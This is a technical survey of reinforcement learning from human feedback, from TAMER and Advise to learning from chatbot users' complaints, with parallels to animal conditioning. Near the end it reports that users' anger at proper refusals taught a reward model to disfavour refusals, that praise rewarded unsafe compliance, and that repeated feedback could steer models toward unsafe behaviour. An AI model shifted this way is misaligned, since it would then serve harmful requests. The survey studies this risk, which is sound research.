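Advise is meant for a learner that receives a programmed reward as well as human feedback. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the two signals complement each other. A chess program that gets +1 for a win and nothing for any earlier move learns nothing until the game ends, but its reward is flawless because it defines the task. A person can judge each move immediately, but she makes mistakes, gets bored and may have low standards.

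Knox and Stone first tried eight ways of combining TAMER with reinforcement learning in Mountain Car. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they retested the four most successful and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. A person had trained TAMER beforehand, and a standard reinforcement learner then used TAMER's predicted ratings, Ĥ, multiplied by a weight β. To succeed fully, a combination had to beat both the reinforcement learner alone and TAMER alone, in total reward and in performance at the end.

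| Method | What the predicted rating changes | Mountain Car | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward becomes R + βĤ | Three of four comparisons won | No significant effect |
| Q augmentation | The action's value becomes Q + βĤ, both for choosing and for learning | Three of four won | Full success |
| Action biasing | Q + βĤ, but only for choosing | Full success | Full success |
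| Control sharing | With probability β, the learner takes the action with the highest Ĥ | Full success | Full success |

The methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action and the less they affected what the learner concluded from its experience. Suppose the dog in the yard receives the programmer's reward of +1 for the house and −1 for each garden tile, and its owner's feedback adds up to +2 over a lap through the centre tile. With reward shaping and β = 1, the lap is worth +1, so the dog again gains by circling. With action biasing, the owner's ratings affect where the dog steps, but the dog still learns that the lap loses it a point, and it keeps this knowledge when the programmer reduces β.

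These tests used a finished model of the trainer's ratings, but Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while the program was learning from the task's reward. They gave the trainer's ratings more weight in situations like those recently trained, and let that weight fade when the training stopped. Action biasing and control sharing both appeared to help, but there were only three runs per condition and the trainer was one of the researchers. Control sharing switches abruptly between two policies, which is a drawback here because it makes the learner's behaviour harder to judge.

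Advise calculates one probability for each action from the feedback and another from the learner's experience of the task, then multiplies them, so it doesn't need a weight. Suppose the dog's own experience gives going up a probability of 30 per cent and going right 70 per cent, while the owner's feedback gives 94 and 6. Multiplying and rescaling gives going up a probability of about 87 per cent. If the dog had no feedback for this tile, the feedback probabilities would be 50 and 50, which would leave the probabilities from experience unchanged.

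Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of Knox and Stone's methods on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. A program simulated the teacher, so they could control how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was right. The table shows total reward over 300 games of Pac-Man as a share of the maximum possible, where zero is the result for the same learner without a teacher.

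| Method | Every action rated, always correctly | Half of actions rated, 80% correctly | Every action rated, 55% correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.17 | −0.47 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | −0.18 | −2.87 |

Control sharing, one of the two best methods in Knox and Stone's comparison, did worst in all three conditions. It lets the teacher's model choose the action by itself some of the time, which hurts performance when the teacher is often wrong. Reward shaping again led to loops. In Frogger, any bonus larger than 1 could make the learner loop endlessly, and Pac-Man moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came close.

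The comparison favours Advise, because the researchers gave it the true value of C but tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and did not retune them when the feedback got worse. With the 55 per cent teacher, action biasing did best when they set its reward for feedback to zero. It then ignored the teacher and performed as well as Advise. The real advantage of Advise is that it does not need retuning for each task. In a larger version of Frogger, with more than 33,000 states, Advise still helped, while the other three methods made almost no difference with their old settings.

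Someone still has to guess C, the teacher's reliability. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 made the feedback nearly useless. Assuming 1.0 made learning faster in both games, but it is risky because a single mistaken "wrong" then reduces an action's probability to zero, so the learner never tries the action again and never receives the feedback that would correct the mistake. Griffith and colleagues left the problem of estimating C from the teacher's feedback for later work.

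### Twenty-six human teachers

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried the method with real people in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Twenty-six volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one button for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused after each move, so it was clear which move they were judging. A learner then played 1,000 games using this feedback, with C set to 0.7.

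On one board, the learner averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with human teachers. On a harder board, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to produce higher scores than the human ones. But it was based on only one way of winning and criticised good moves that were part of other strategies, whereas people approved of several strategies. The results show that ordinary people's feedback is useful, although this simulated teacher was not very hard to beat. They also show the danger of assuming that each situation has only one right action.

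Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the formula, which treats every verdict as independent evidence. Someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. If an owner wrongly believes that a step is correct and praises it five times, a dog that assumes C = 0.7 will be almost 99 per cent sure that the step is correct, although it has learned only that she believes so.

Advise has a different problem when teachers judge a learner against its past behaviour, as the workers in MacGlashan and colleagues' study did. If they praise a poor step because it improves on earlier ones, Advise counts the praise as evidence that the step is right. After praising it five times, a teacher would have to criticise it five times just to bring the probability that it is right back to one half. A programmer could give older feedback less weight, but the learner would then also forget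 lessons that were still correct.

### When the teacher says nothing

In Cederborg and colleagues' study, teachers gave no feedback on about 30 per cent of moves. TAMER and Advise learn nothing from this silence, which wastes information if the teacher is silent for a reason. Some people praise good steps and say nothing about mistakes, while others comment only when something goes wrong.

Suppose the dog thinks a step is equally likely to be right or wrong, and its owner says nothing:

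- If she praises 70 per cent of right steps and never reacts to wrong ones, the step is right with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 1), or about 23 per cent.
- If she scolds 70 per cent of wrong steps and never reacts to right ones, the step is right with probability 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 77 per cent.

A dog can take silence as disapproval from an owner who usually rewards right steps but rarely punishes wrong ones, and as approval from an owner who usually punishes wrong steps but rarely rewards right ones. If an owner reacts equally often to right and wrong steps, the dog can't learn from silence whether a step was right.

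*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) presents two algorithms based on this idea. SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) assumes how often the teacher makes mistakes and how often she stays silent after right and wrong actions, then looks for the target policy that best explains her feedback. I-SABL (Inferring SABL) instead infers how often she stays silent, along with the policy.

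The dog can use explicit feedback to learn both which steps are right and what silence means, even though learning each depends on knowing the other. Suppose the dog has gone up from the start tile four times and right four times. Going up earned praise three times and silence once, while going right met with silence every time. The praise suggests that up is correct. If the owner also scolded three out of four mistakes, the chance of four silences in a row after a wrong step would be only about 0.4 per cent, so she probably doesn't scold. The dog can then treat silence as a sign that it should try something else, even on a tile where it has never been praised or scolded.

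Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that earlier algorithms assumed all trainers give feedback in the same way. In the user studies, people used a variety of strategies, and both algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as a number. But the task that people taught was a contextual bandit, in which the learner responds to one situation at a time and its actions don't affect which situation comes next. Loftin et al. got similar results in tasks with sequences of actions, but only with simulated trainers, whose use of silence the researchers had programmed.

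Cederborg and colleagues tested silence more simply, by counting every unrated move as "good" or every unrated move as "bad". Counting silence as good gave better results, even with teachers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. This may be partly because people are silent when they are satisfied, but some of the benefit came from copying a competent player. The moves in the videos were much better than random ones, and when the researchers labelled every move "good", without any teacher, the learner did significantly better than when they labelled every move "bad".

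Telling people what silence would mean didn't help either. Teachers who were told that Pac-Man would take silence as approval gave less useful feedback than they had under the open-ended instructions. On the harder board, the learner's average fell from 413 to 371, about the same as with the simulated teacher. Inferring a teacher's habits may be safer than prescribing them.

Silence from a chatbot's users is harder to interpret because nearly all of them rarely rate replies. Suppose they give a thumbs-up to 3 per cent of good replies and a thumbs-down to 1 per cent of bad ones. If good and bad replies are equally common, an unrated reply has a 49.5 per cent chance of being good, so the lack of a rating is almost no evidence of its quality. Some developers still count silence as disapproval, as Meta did when it treated replies without a heart as negative examples.

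### Faces, eyes and mouse movements

A teacher who presses no button may still smile, frown or stop reading. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) filmed 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, as they trained a TAMER learner to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would help train the learner, but only key presses did, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a busy museum.

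The researchers later used recordings of 498 visitors to build a neural network that predicted from a person's face whether a key press was positive or negative. In a simulation, a learner could learn from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who believed their expressions counted, because they tended to exaggerate them. Competition between trainers also made faces more expressive.

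This is limited evidence about unspoken reactions, because an exaggerated smile for the camera is a deliberate signal, much like a button press. The network also learned from moments when people were giving feedback with the keys, so its accuracy doesn't show what can be inferred from a trainer's face when the trainer has chosen to do nothing.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for similar signals in people reading chatbot replies. Online workers asked questions about topics of their choice, and in about half of the tasks they saw two replies side by side and said which they preferred. About ten times a second, a website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

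Reward models that saw only the text predicted the workers' choices correctly about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. All the replies came from capable models and few contained obvious errors, so the text gave little indication of which reply a worker would prefer. A model that used the reading data reached 64 per cent. The most useful clues were how long people spent on each reply and how far they read, since people tend to finish a reply they like. Removing the gaze data lowered accuracy to 63 per cent, while removing the mouse data lowered it to 61. Mouse data is most informative for long replies, because people have to move the mouse to scroll through them.

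The 64 per cent is probably a little too high. Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all of their data, including the choices they later tested the model on. Accuracy was 61 per cent when every measurement was included. The workers also knew they would have to choose between the replies, which may have made them read more carefully than ordinary users do.

The researchers then trained eight small language models to favour the replies that each reward model predicted people would prefer. Another language model scored the results out of ten. Predictions from text alone improved the average score by 0.12 points, and predictions from mouse data without gaze improved it by 0.35. Training on the workers' actual choices improved it by only 0.11, even though the reward model that used mouse data had learned from those same choices. Chang and colleagues attribute the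 difference to confidence. The predictions came with a probability, so training could give more weight to clear preferences, whereas a worker's choice counted the same however strong her preference was.

People who don't want to teach can stop pressing a feedback button, but they can't easily avoid scrolling when they read a long reply. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track users' mouse and eye movements without consent.

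## Correction: saying what was wrong or what to do instead

A learner that has been punished for an action still has to find the right one, and a correction shortens or removes that search. Suppose a robot has eight possible actions and only one is right. If it tries them one after another and is told only "right" or "wrong", it needs 4.5 attempts on average. If its teacher names the right action after the first mistake, it needs at most two.

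Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Naming one of n actions carries log₂ n bits, so naming one of eight carries three, while a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one and usually less. If the robot picks one of the eight actions at random, it will hear "wrong" seven times out of eight, and the verdict will carry only about 0.54 bits on average. On the start tile of the yard, the two kinds of feedback are equally informative, because the dog has only two possible steps, and telling it that stepping right was wrong also tells it to step up.

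Teachers can't always name the right action. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tennis coach who advises a student to adjust the angle, speed or force of a stroke slightly, and only occasionally congratulates or criticises. Few coaches could give the correct racket angle in degrees, but many can see which way the racket should turn.

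### "More" and "less"

In 2015, Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar introduced COACH ("Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans"), an algorithm that learns from this kind of advice. It is for actions that are quantities, such as a speed or a steering angle. It shares only its name with the COACH algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, whose teachers give verdicts.

*Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that learns from corrections. The teacher watches the learner and, when an action looks wrong, gives a signal, h, of +1 for "more" or −1 for "less". An action with several parts, such as steering and braking, has a separate signal for each. The designer fixes an error size, e, so the teacher is in effect asking for a change of h × e. The algorithm needs no reward and doesn't estimate value.

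To decide how much of that change to make, COACH also learns to predict the teacher's corrections. If it kept a separate prediction, H(s), for each state, every correction would move the prediction part of the way towards the signal:

H(s) ← H(s) + β[h − H(s)],

where β sets how far it moves. The action π(s) then changes in proportion to the size of the prediction, regardless of its sign:

π(s) ← π(s) + |H(s)| × h × e.

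Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second, e is 0.2, β is 0.5 and H starts at 0. The teacher says "slower", which moves H to −0.5 and the speed to 0.9. She says "slower" again, which moves H to −0.75 and the speed to 0.75. Then she says "faster", and H becomes 0.125 and the speed rises only to 0.775. The steps grow when corrections repeat in one direction, which suggests that the speed is far off, and shrink after a reversal, which suggests that the right speed is close. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version that adds a constant to |H(s)|, which guarantees that every correction has some effect.

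Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used a neural network to train policies from camera images. Their version stores each corrected action as an example and trains on it repeatedly, instead of predicting corrections. They tested it on a simulated racing car, a small road-following robot and a robot arm, and found that it could learn in the same time that a standard reinforcement learner spent making no progress.

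Those stored examples can become misleading. When the robot drives at 1 metre per second and the teacher says "slower", the program records 0.8 as the right speed. If the right speed is really 0.4 and the robot later gets down to 0.5, the old example will push it back towards 0.8. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticises COACH-type methods for treating corrected actions as optimal, and points out that they often have to discard all but the most recent feedback. Its own method treats each correction as a set of acceptable actions, such as all speeds below 1 metre per second, and combines the sets, so the old correction is still valid when the robot is driving at 0.5.

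### How much a direction is worth

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, trained a network on corrections such as "more to the left" so that it could predict the correction for an action nobody had judged. The program applied the predicted correction to the action it was about to take, then corrected the result, and repeated this until the changes became small. During training it did this in every other attempt at the task, so that it would reach rewards it was unlikely to find by chance, and it learned from those rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

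In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 directions from a simulated teacher cut training time by about a third. Good-or-bad scores needed five times as many labels to give the same improvement. For steering a four-legged robot to a goal, 350 to 500 directions were enough, while scores took almost ten times as many. Demonstrations did about as well as directions in billiards, but the robot task needed only 50 to 100 of them.

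Saying "left", "right" or "fine" conveys at most 1.58 bits, not much more than the one bit a good-or-bad score can convey, so the number of possible answers doesn't explain this advantage. The researchers counted a billiards shot as good only if it was within five degrees of the right direction. A random shot meets that standard about once in 36 attempts, so almost every score would be "bad", which doesn't indicate which way to turn.

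Schiavi and colleagues also gave 500 corrections themselves, in less than 40 minutes, and the resulting policy took a real robot through several obstacle courses with few collisions. Their method works best for small adjustments. When they rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate in simulation fell from 93 to 72 per cent, and 500 corrections raised it to 82. In an unfamiliar building with doorways and narrow corridors, where the robot needed to change direction by more than 60 degrees, learned corrections lowered its success rate from 68 to 61 per cent and raised its collision rate from 4 to 21 per cent. Perfect corrections would have raised the success rate to 93 per cent, so the problem was that the method predicted corrections poorly.

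A teacher can also add a correction to a reward or punishment. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) found that TAMER learned faster when a simulated teacher also pointed out what would have been better. Pointing out what would have been worse was less useful. The experiment didn't measure how much extra effort giving this feedback would take a person.

### People who judge and people who advise

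Bignold and colleagues studied that human side with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. The students trained a program to solve Mountain Car, the valley-driving task that Knox and Stone had used to test TAMER. They all first heard an explanation of the best solution. Ten students then judged the car's last action by pressing one key to agree or another to disagree. The other ten told the car to accelerate left or right on its next step, and it obeyed. These commands count as instruction in this report, but like a full correction, they specify the right action.

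Each student had half a second per step to respond and could stop at any time. The advisers were almost twice as accurate as the judges, and their accuracy varied much less. They gave advice on more than twice as many steps, which Bignold and colleagues interpret as willingness to help for longer. They also responded at almost twice as large a share of their opportunities.

The difference in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the difference in the number of steps is fairly unlikely to be (p = 0.037). The evidence on the share of opportunities is weaker, since its p-value is 0.11 and researchers usually require less than 0.05. Bignold and colleagues set their threshold at 0.1146 because the groups were small, but this is exactly the p-value of another of their results, so the threshold does little to guard against chance findings. Most students in both groups said they were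 happy with the time they had spent, so the trial doesn't show that people enjoy advising more.

The researchers think advice worked better because of timing. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same from one step to the next, so "left" is probably still right if it arrives a step late. An untrained car chooses almost at random, so a late "disagree" may apply to a different action. Judges would probably do better in a task that waited for their answer, as the virtual yard does. The result does not show that advice was better because it carried more bits, since both groups had two keys and no key press could carry more than one bit.

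Judging may still be easier to explain. Before training, the judges rated their own understanding of the task slightly higher than the advisers rated theirs, and the two groups' instructions differed only in how to give feedback.

### What users say next

Chatbot users correct the model in ordinary language without being asked. A user may report that some code doesn't run, repeat an instruction that the model ignored, or ask for a less formal tone. Developers have to find these messages before they can learn from them.

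In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used a language model to classify each user's next message. About 82 per cent of these messages contained no explicit feedback, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. In a smaller sample that the researchers checked by hand, 86 per cent of the messages without explicit feedback were unrelated new requests.

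These proportions are reversed when researchers ask people to train something. In Bignold and colleagues' trial, 66 per cent of the judges' verdicts were positive. People who have agreed to teach encourage the learner, but someone who just wants an email written takes it without comment.

The share of messages that contain feedback also depends on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. Their sample was also small, and earlier researchers had picked out many of the conversations because they contained feedback.

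Peng and colleagues sorted the follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit praise. Because praise was rare, they also counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. They discarded the neutral level, numbered the other four from 1 to 4, and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 examples. For each reply, the model estimates the probability that the user's reaction will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reply's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give 2.6.

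The larger of the two reward models did about as well overall as eight others trained on comparisons. It scored lower on one standard test, with 86.0 per cent against 95.1 for the best of the others, but higher on a test in which a wrong reply may have the more attractive style, with 69.7 per cent against 62.8. For a fixed amount of data, reward models also improved when the feedback came from more users.

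### The same reply in hindsight

A reward model reduces a message such as "I asked for a table" to a number, which loses the most useful information in it, that the user wanted a table. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, keep that information by relying on the language model's own ability to understand the complaint.

After the user responds to a reply, the program gives the same model the original request again, this time with the user's response included as a guide. The model doesn't write a new reply. Instead, the program goes through the old reply token by token and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token with and without the user's response in view. The difference is the token's advantage:

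A = log p(token, with the response) − log p(token, without it).

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues use the same update, but with the teacher's verdict instead of a number calculated for each token.

In one example from the research, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES but continues with a full sentence, and the user complains. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.84 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.06. The advantages are about +0.18 and −2.3, so training barely changes the probability of "YES" but strongly discourages the model from continuing. If the user had only pressed thumbs-down, an algorithm that gives every token the same credit would have penalised the correct "YES" as well.

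The method also handles the many follow-ups that contain no feedback. When a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 was, the advantages were close to zero throughout the email, because the arithmetic question was irrelevant to how to write it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. The table shows results for one of them, Qwen3-8B, after this training and after training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

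| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest and nearly disappear with random conversations, but they do seem to come from the users' messages. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the replies in the selected conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas their own method raised it to 46.1. The same training slightly lowered that model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

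Adapting to a single user worked much better, at least with simulated users. For a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, the trained model beat the original in more than 85 per cent of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When that user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted.

### A hint at the point of the mistake

Credit assignment is harder for coding agents than for chatbots, because a single attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an attempt in which the company's coding model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The failed call hardly affects the reward for the whole attempt, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

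Cursor goes back to the faulty step and inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the unavailable tool and more likely to choose one that exists. For that step only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. The model still learns from the rest of the attempt through the overall reward.

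This is close to Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, but the correction comes from the developers' training process, and the developers decide where to put it. The hint's position shows which action was wrong, and its wording indicates what to do instead. Cursor used such hints to improve coding style, communication and tool use. It changed several other parts of the training at the same time and published no test of how much the hints contributed.

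### Is users' feedback good enough to train on?

Liu and colleagues are more sceptical about learning from conversations. They took replies that users had complained about in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection in which people were mostly testing chatbots, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite each reply in two ways. One rewrite used only the user's request, while the other also used the original reply and the complaint. A reward model then scored both.

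In the LMSYS data, the rewrite that used the complaint won only 48 per cent of the time even when the reward model could see the complaint, and 19 per cent when it saw only the request.

The researchers then trained smaller models on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. These are the results for Vicuna-7B with the WildChat data:

| Training | MT-Bench (80 two-part questions) | WildBench (longer, harder requests) |
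|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Rewrites based on the request alone | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Rewrites that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints helped with short questions but made the model worse on harder ones than it was before training. A second model, Mistral-7B, also did better on MT-Bench and worse on WildBench when the rewrites it was trained on used the complaints.

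In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued that the problem was how researchers had measured the benefit. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and made four damaged versions of each, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, which gave them 2,000 answers with known errors. Two models then revised the answers, with or without simulated user feedback. The table shows how often the models fixed the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested each of the two weaker kinds of feedback on a sample of 400 answers.

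| Feedback | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a bare "wrong" helped, but for the smaller model a full correction was worth about three times as much.

The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the revisions without seeing the feedback. For the larger model's revisions, the judge preferred those made without feedback by 37.8 to 27.2 per cent and called the rest ties. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6 per cent of the time. Yet it almost always preferred an original answer to a damaged but otherwise identical one. Revisions made without feedback tended to improve style rather than content, and the better style seems to have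 led the judge to give errors less weight.

Results were similar for 1,000 real complaints. The larger model resolved the problem in 89 per cent of cases with feedback and 70 per cent without, and the smaller model in 53 and 26 per cent. These figures are less reliable because the automatic check for whether a revision had solved the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the artificial errors. A model can also be expected to meet a user's wish more often when it knows what the wish is.

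Both studies found that automatic judges tend not to favour replies that use feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' explanation fits Liu and colleagues' figure of 19 per cent well, since a scorer given only the request has no information about what the user found missing. It fits the 48 per cent figure less well, because that scorer was given the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training, but they trained no models, so they haven't accounted for the lower WildBench scores.

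A better explanation for those scores may be that a complaint can be right for one user and wrong for another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is the right revision, but a model trained to give it in response to the original request will offer vegan food to everyone who asks for pasta. They used a language model to remove such cases, and it kept only 47.9 per cent of the feedback. Liu and colleagues did not filter their data this way. They suspect instead that training a model to guess unstated wishes makes it follow explicit instructions less closely, which would matter most on WildBench, where requests are detailed.

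Some of the noise also came from their feedback detector. In a test on hand-labelled conversations, 39 per cent of the messages it marked as feedback were not feedback.

The findings are compatible because a complaint usually helps a model repair the reply it refers to, but can be a poor guide to how the model should answer other people. Kleine Buening and colleagues' results are the best evidence here that training on such messages can help in general. Their gains on instruction-following and knowledge, which don't depend on a judge's taste, were about one percentage point.

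### Anger at a proper refusal

Some complaints should not change the model. Peng and colleagues found that some users reacted angrily when a chatbot rightly refused a request. They used a language model to find these cases, and it corrected 572 labels in a set of 186,000 examples.

Those few labels had a large effect. On a test of whether the smaller reward model preferred a refusal when a request was unsafe, its score rose from 28.5 per cent without the corrected labels to 90.4 per cent with them. On harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right choice, its score fell from 97.0 per cent to 72.0 per cent. The uncorrected model had apparently learned that users dislike refusals, whatever the reason.

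Praise can be just as misleading. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, and encouraged it to go further. Partly for this reason, the requests that led to praise in LMSYS were on average of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of replies in both collections, so most complaints were about something else. But the 572 labels show that rare cases can still do damage.

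Kleine Buening and colleagues' method has no defence against this, because it treats whatever the user writes as a guide to a better answer. They warn that people could use repeated feedback to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. One remedy they suggest, but have not tested, is to add principles to the prompt that contains the user's response, so that the model would have a reason to disregard some complaints.

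## What psychology found about reinforcement, and what carries over

Designers of interactive learners have borrowed freely from animal training, including the lure used to teach a robot to go to a cylinder. They assume that a program learns from consequences much as an animal does. Some findings about animals do hold for programs, but in other cases the program does the opposite.

### Cats in boxes

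In *Animal intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) describes shutting hungry cats in boxes with food outside. In one box, a cat could open the door by clawing at a loop. Cat 12 took 160, 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds to get out on its first six trials, an average of 64 seconds. Over the last six of its 24 trials, it averaged 7 seconds. The cat first hit the loop by accident while scrambling about, and it gradually stopped making useless movements.

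Thorndike derived the *law of effect* from such experiments. A response that brings satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur, while one that brings discomfort becomes less likely to recur. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. He argued that practice alone could not explain the learning, because an animal often makes the wrong move many times before it finds the right one, so repetition alone would favor the wrong move.

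The COACH algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues follows this law, because any praise makes the praised action more likely and stronger praise has a larger effect. TAMER does not, because praise weaker than it predicted lowers the reward it expects for that action.

### Learning from surprise

Animals also seem to compare what they get with what they expected. In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal learns that a signal predicts a reward:

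ΔV = α(r − V).

V is the reward the animal predicts, r is the reward it receives, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a bell always comes before food with a reward of 1, the animal expects nothing at first, and α is 0.2.

| Trial | Predicted reward | Received minus predicted | Change in V | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.488 |

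The animal learns less from each trial than from the one before, because the food surprises it less. TAMER's simplest update uses the same rule, with the teacher's rating in place of the food.

Rescorla and Wagner's model adds up the predictions of signals that occur together. This explains *blocking*, which *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* (Edgar, 1984) describes. Leon Kamin trained animals with one signal, then added a second, and found that they learned almost nothing about the second. If a light already predicts a reward of 1 and a new tone predicts 0, the two together predict 1. The reward is then fully expected, so the tone's value stays at 0. When Kamin added an unexpected second outcome five seconds after the first, the blocking disappeared.

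Blocking should carry over to the version of TAMER that played Tetris, because it also adds up weighted measurements. If it has already learned that fewer holes predict praise, another measurement that always changes with the number of holes will gain hardly any weight.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single event. *Temporal-difference learning*, a standard method in reinforcement learning, makes the same kind of correction at every step, and counts the predicted value of the next state as part of what the learner has received:

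ΔV(s) = α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

With γ = 0, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule again. Suppose the dog in the yard gets a reward of +1 for entering the house and no other reward, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On its first walk along the path, only the tile beside the house gains value, rising from 0 to 0.5. On the second walk, the corner tile before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, although the dog has never received a reward for stepping off that tile. Value spreads backwards from the reward, which also explains how a sound that regularly precedes food can become rewarding itself.

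According to *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, brief bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons closely match these prediction errors. But when researchers weakened the link between an odour and a drink of water, the mice's response to the odour followed the dopamine signal rather than the predicted value. An animal and a program that share a learning rule may therefore still turn what they have learned into behaviour differently.

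### The cost of delay

Delaying a reward can make learning extremely slow. Paredes-Ramos, Diaz-Morales and colleagues (2020), in *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, cite an experiment in which rats learned a discrimination task for a reward that came five seconds late. These rats needed a median of 580 trials, while rats that received an immediate signal that the reward was coming needed about 20.

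*Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* attributes the weaker effect of delayed rewards to a problem of credit assignment. A reward strengthens whatever the animal is doing when the reward arrives, and the longer the delay, the more likely the animal has moved on to something else.

If so, it should help to mark the right moment, even with a signal that doesn't show whether the action was correct. Edgar describes experiments by Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas that tested this idea. A rat chose one side of a maze, and the experimenter immediately picked it up, whether or not the choice was correct, and put it in a box for a minute. The rat then received food if it had chosen correctly. It learned well despite the delay. In another experiment, with a two-minute delay, a two-second light or burst of noise worked even better than handling, while rats without any marker didn't learn.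 Rats learned more slowly if the marker came 30 seconds after the choice, so it probably didn't work simply by waking them up.

Edgar tried the same thing with pigeons. A marker didn't help in eight experiments where lights on the key signaled each trial. He suggests that the lights may already have drawn the birds' attention to what mattered. In the last three experiments, nothing signaled a trial, and the marker clearly helped.

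That may be why evidence for the clicker, a small noisemaker popular with dog trainers, is mixed. Paredes-Ramos and colleagues taught 20 piglets to fetch, and those trained with a clicker needed fewer repetitions than those that heard "very good". The spoken words take longer, so they mark the moment less exactly. But the clicker group did worse in a later test of choosing between objects. The study also had no group that received food alone.

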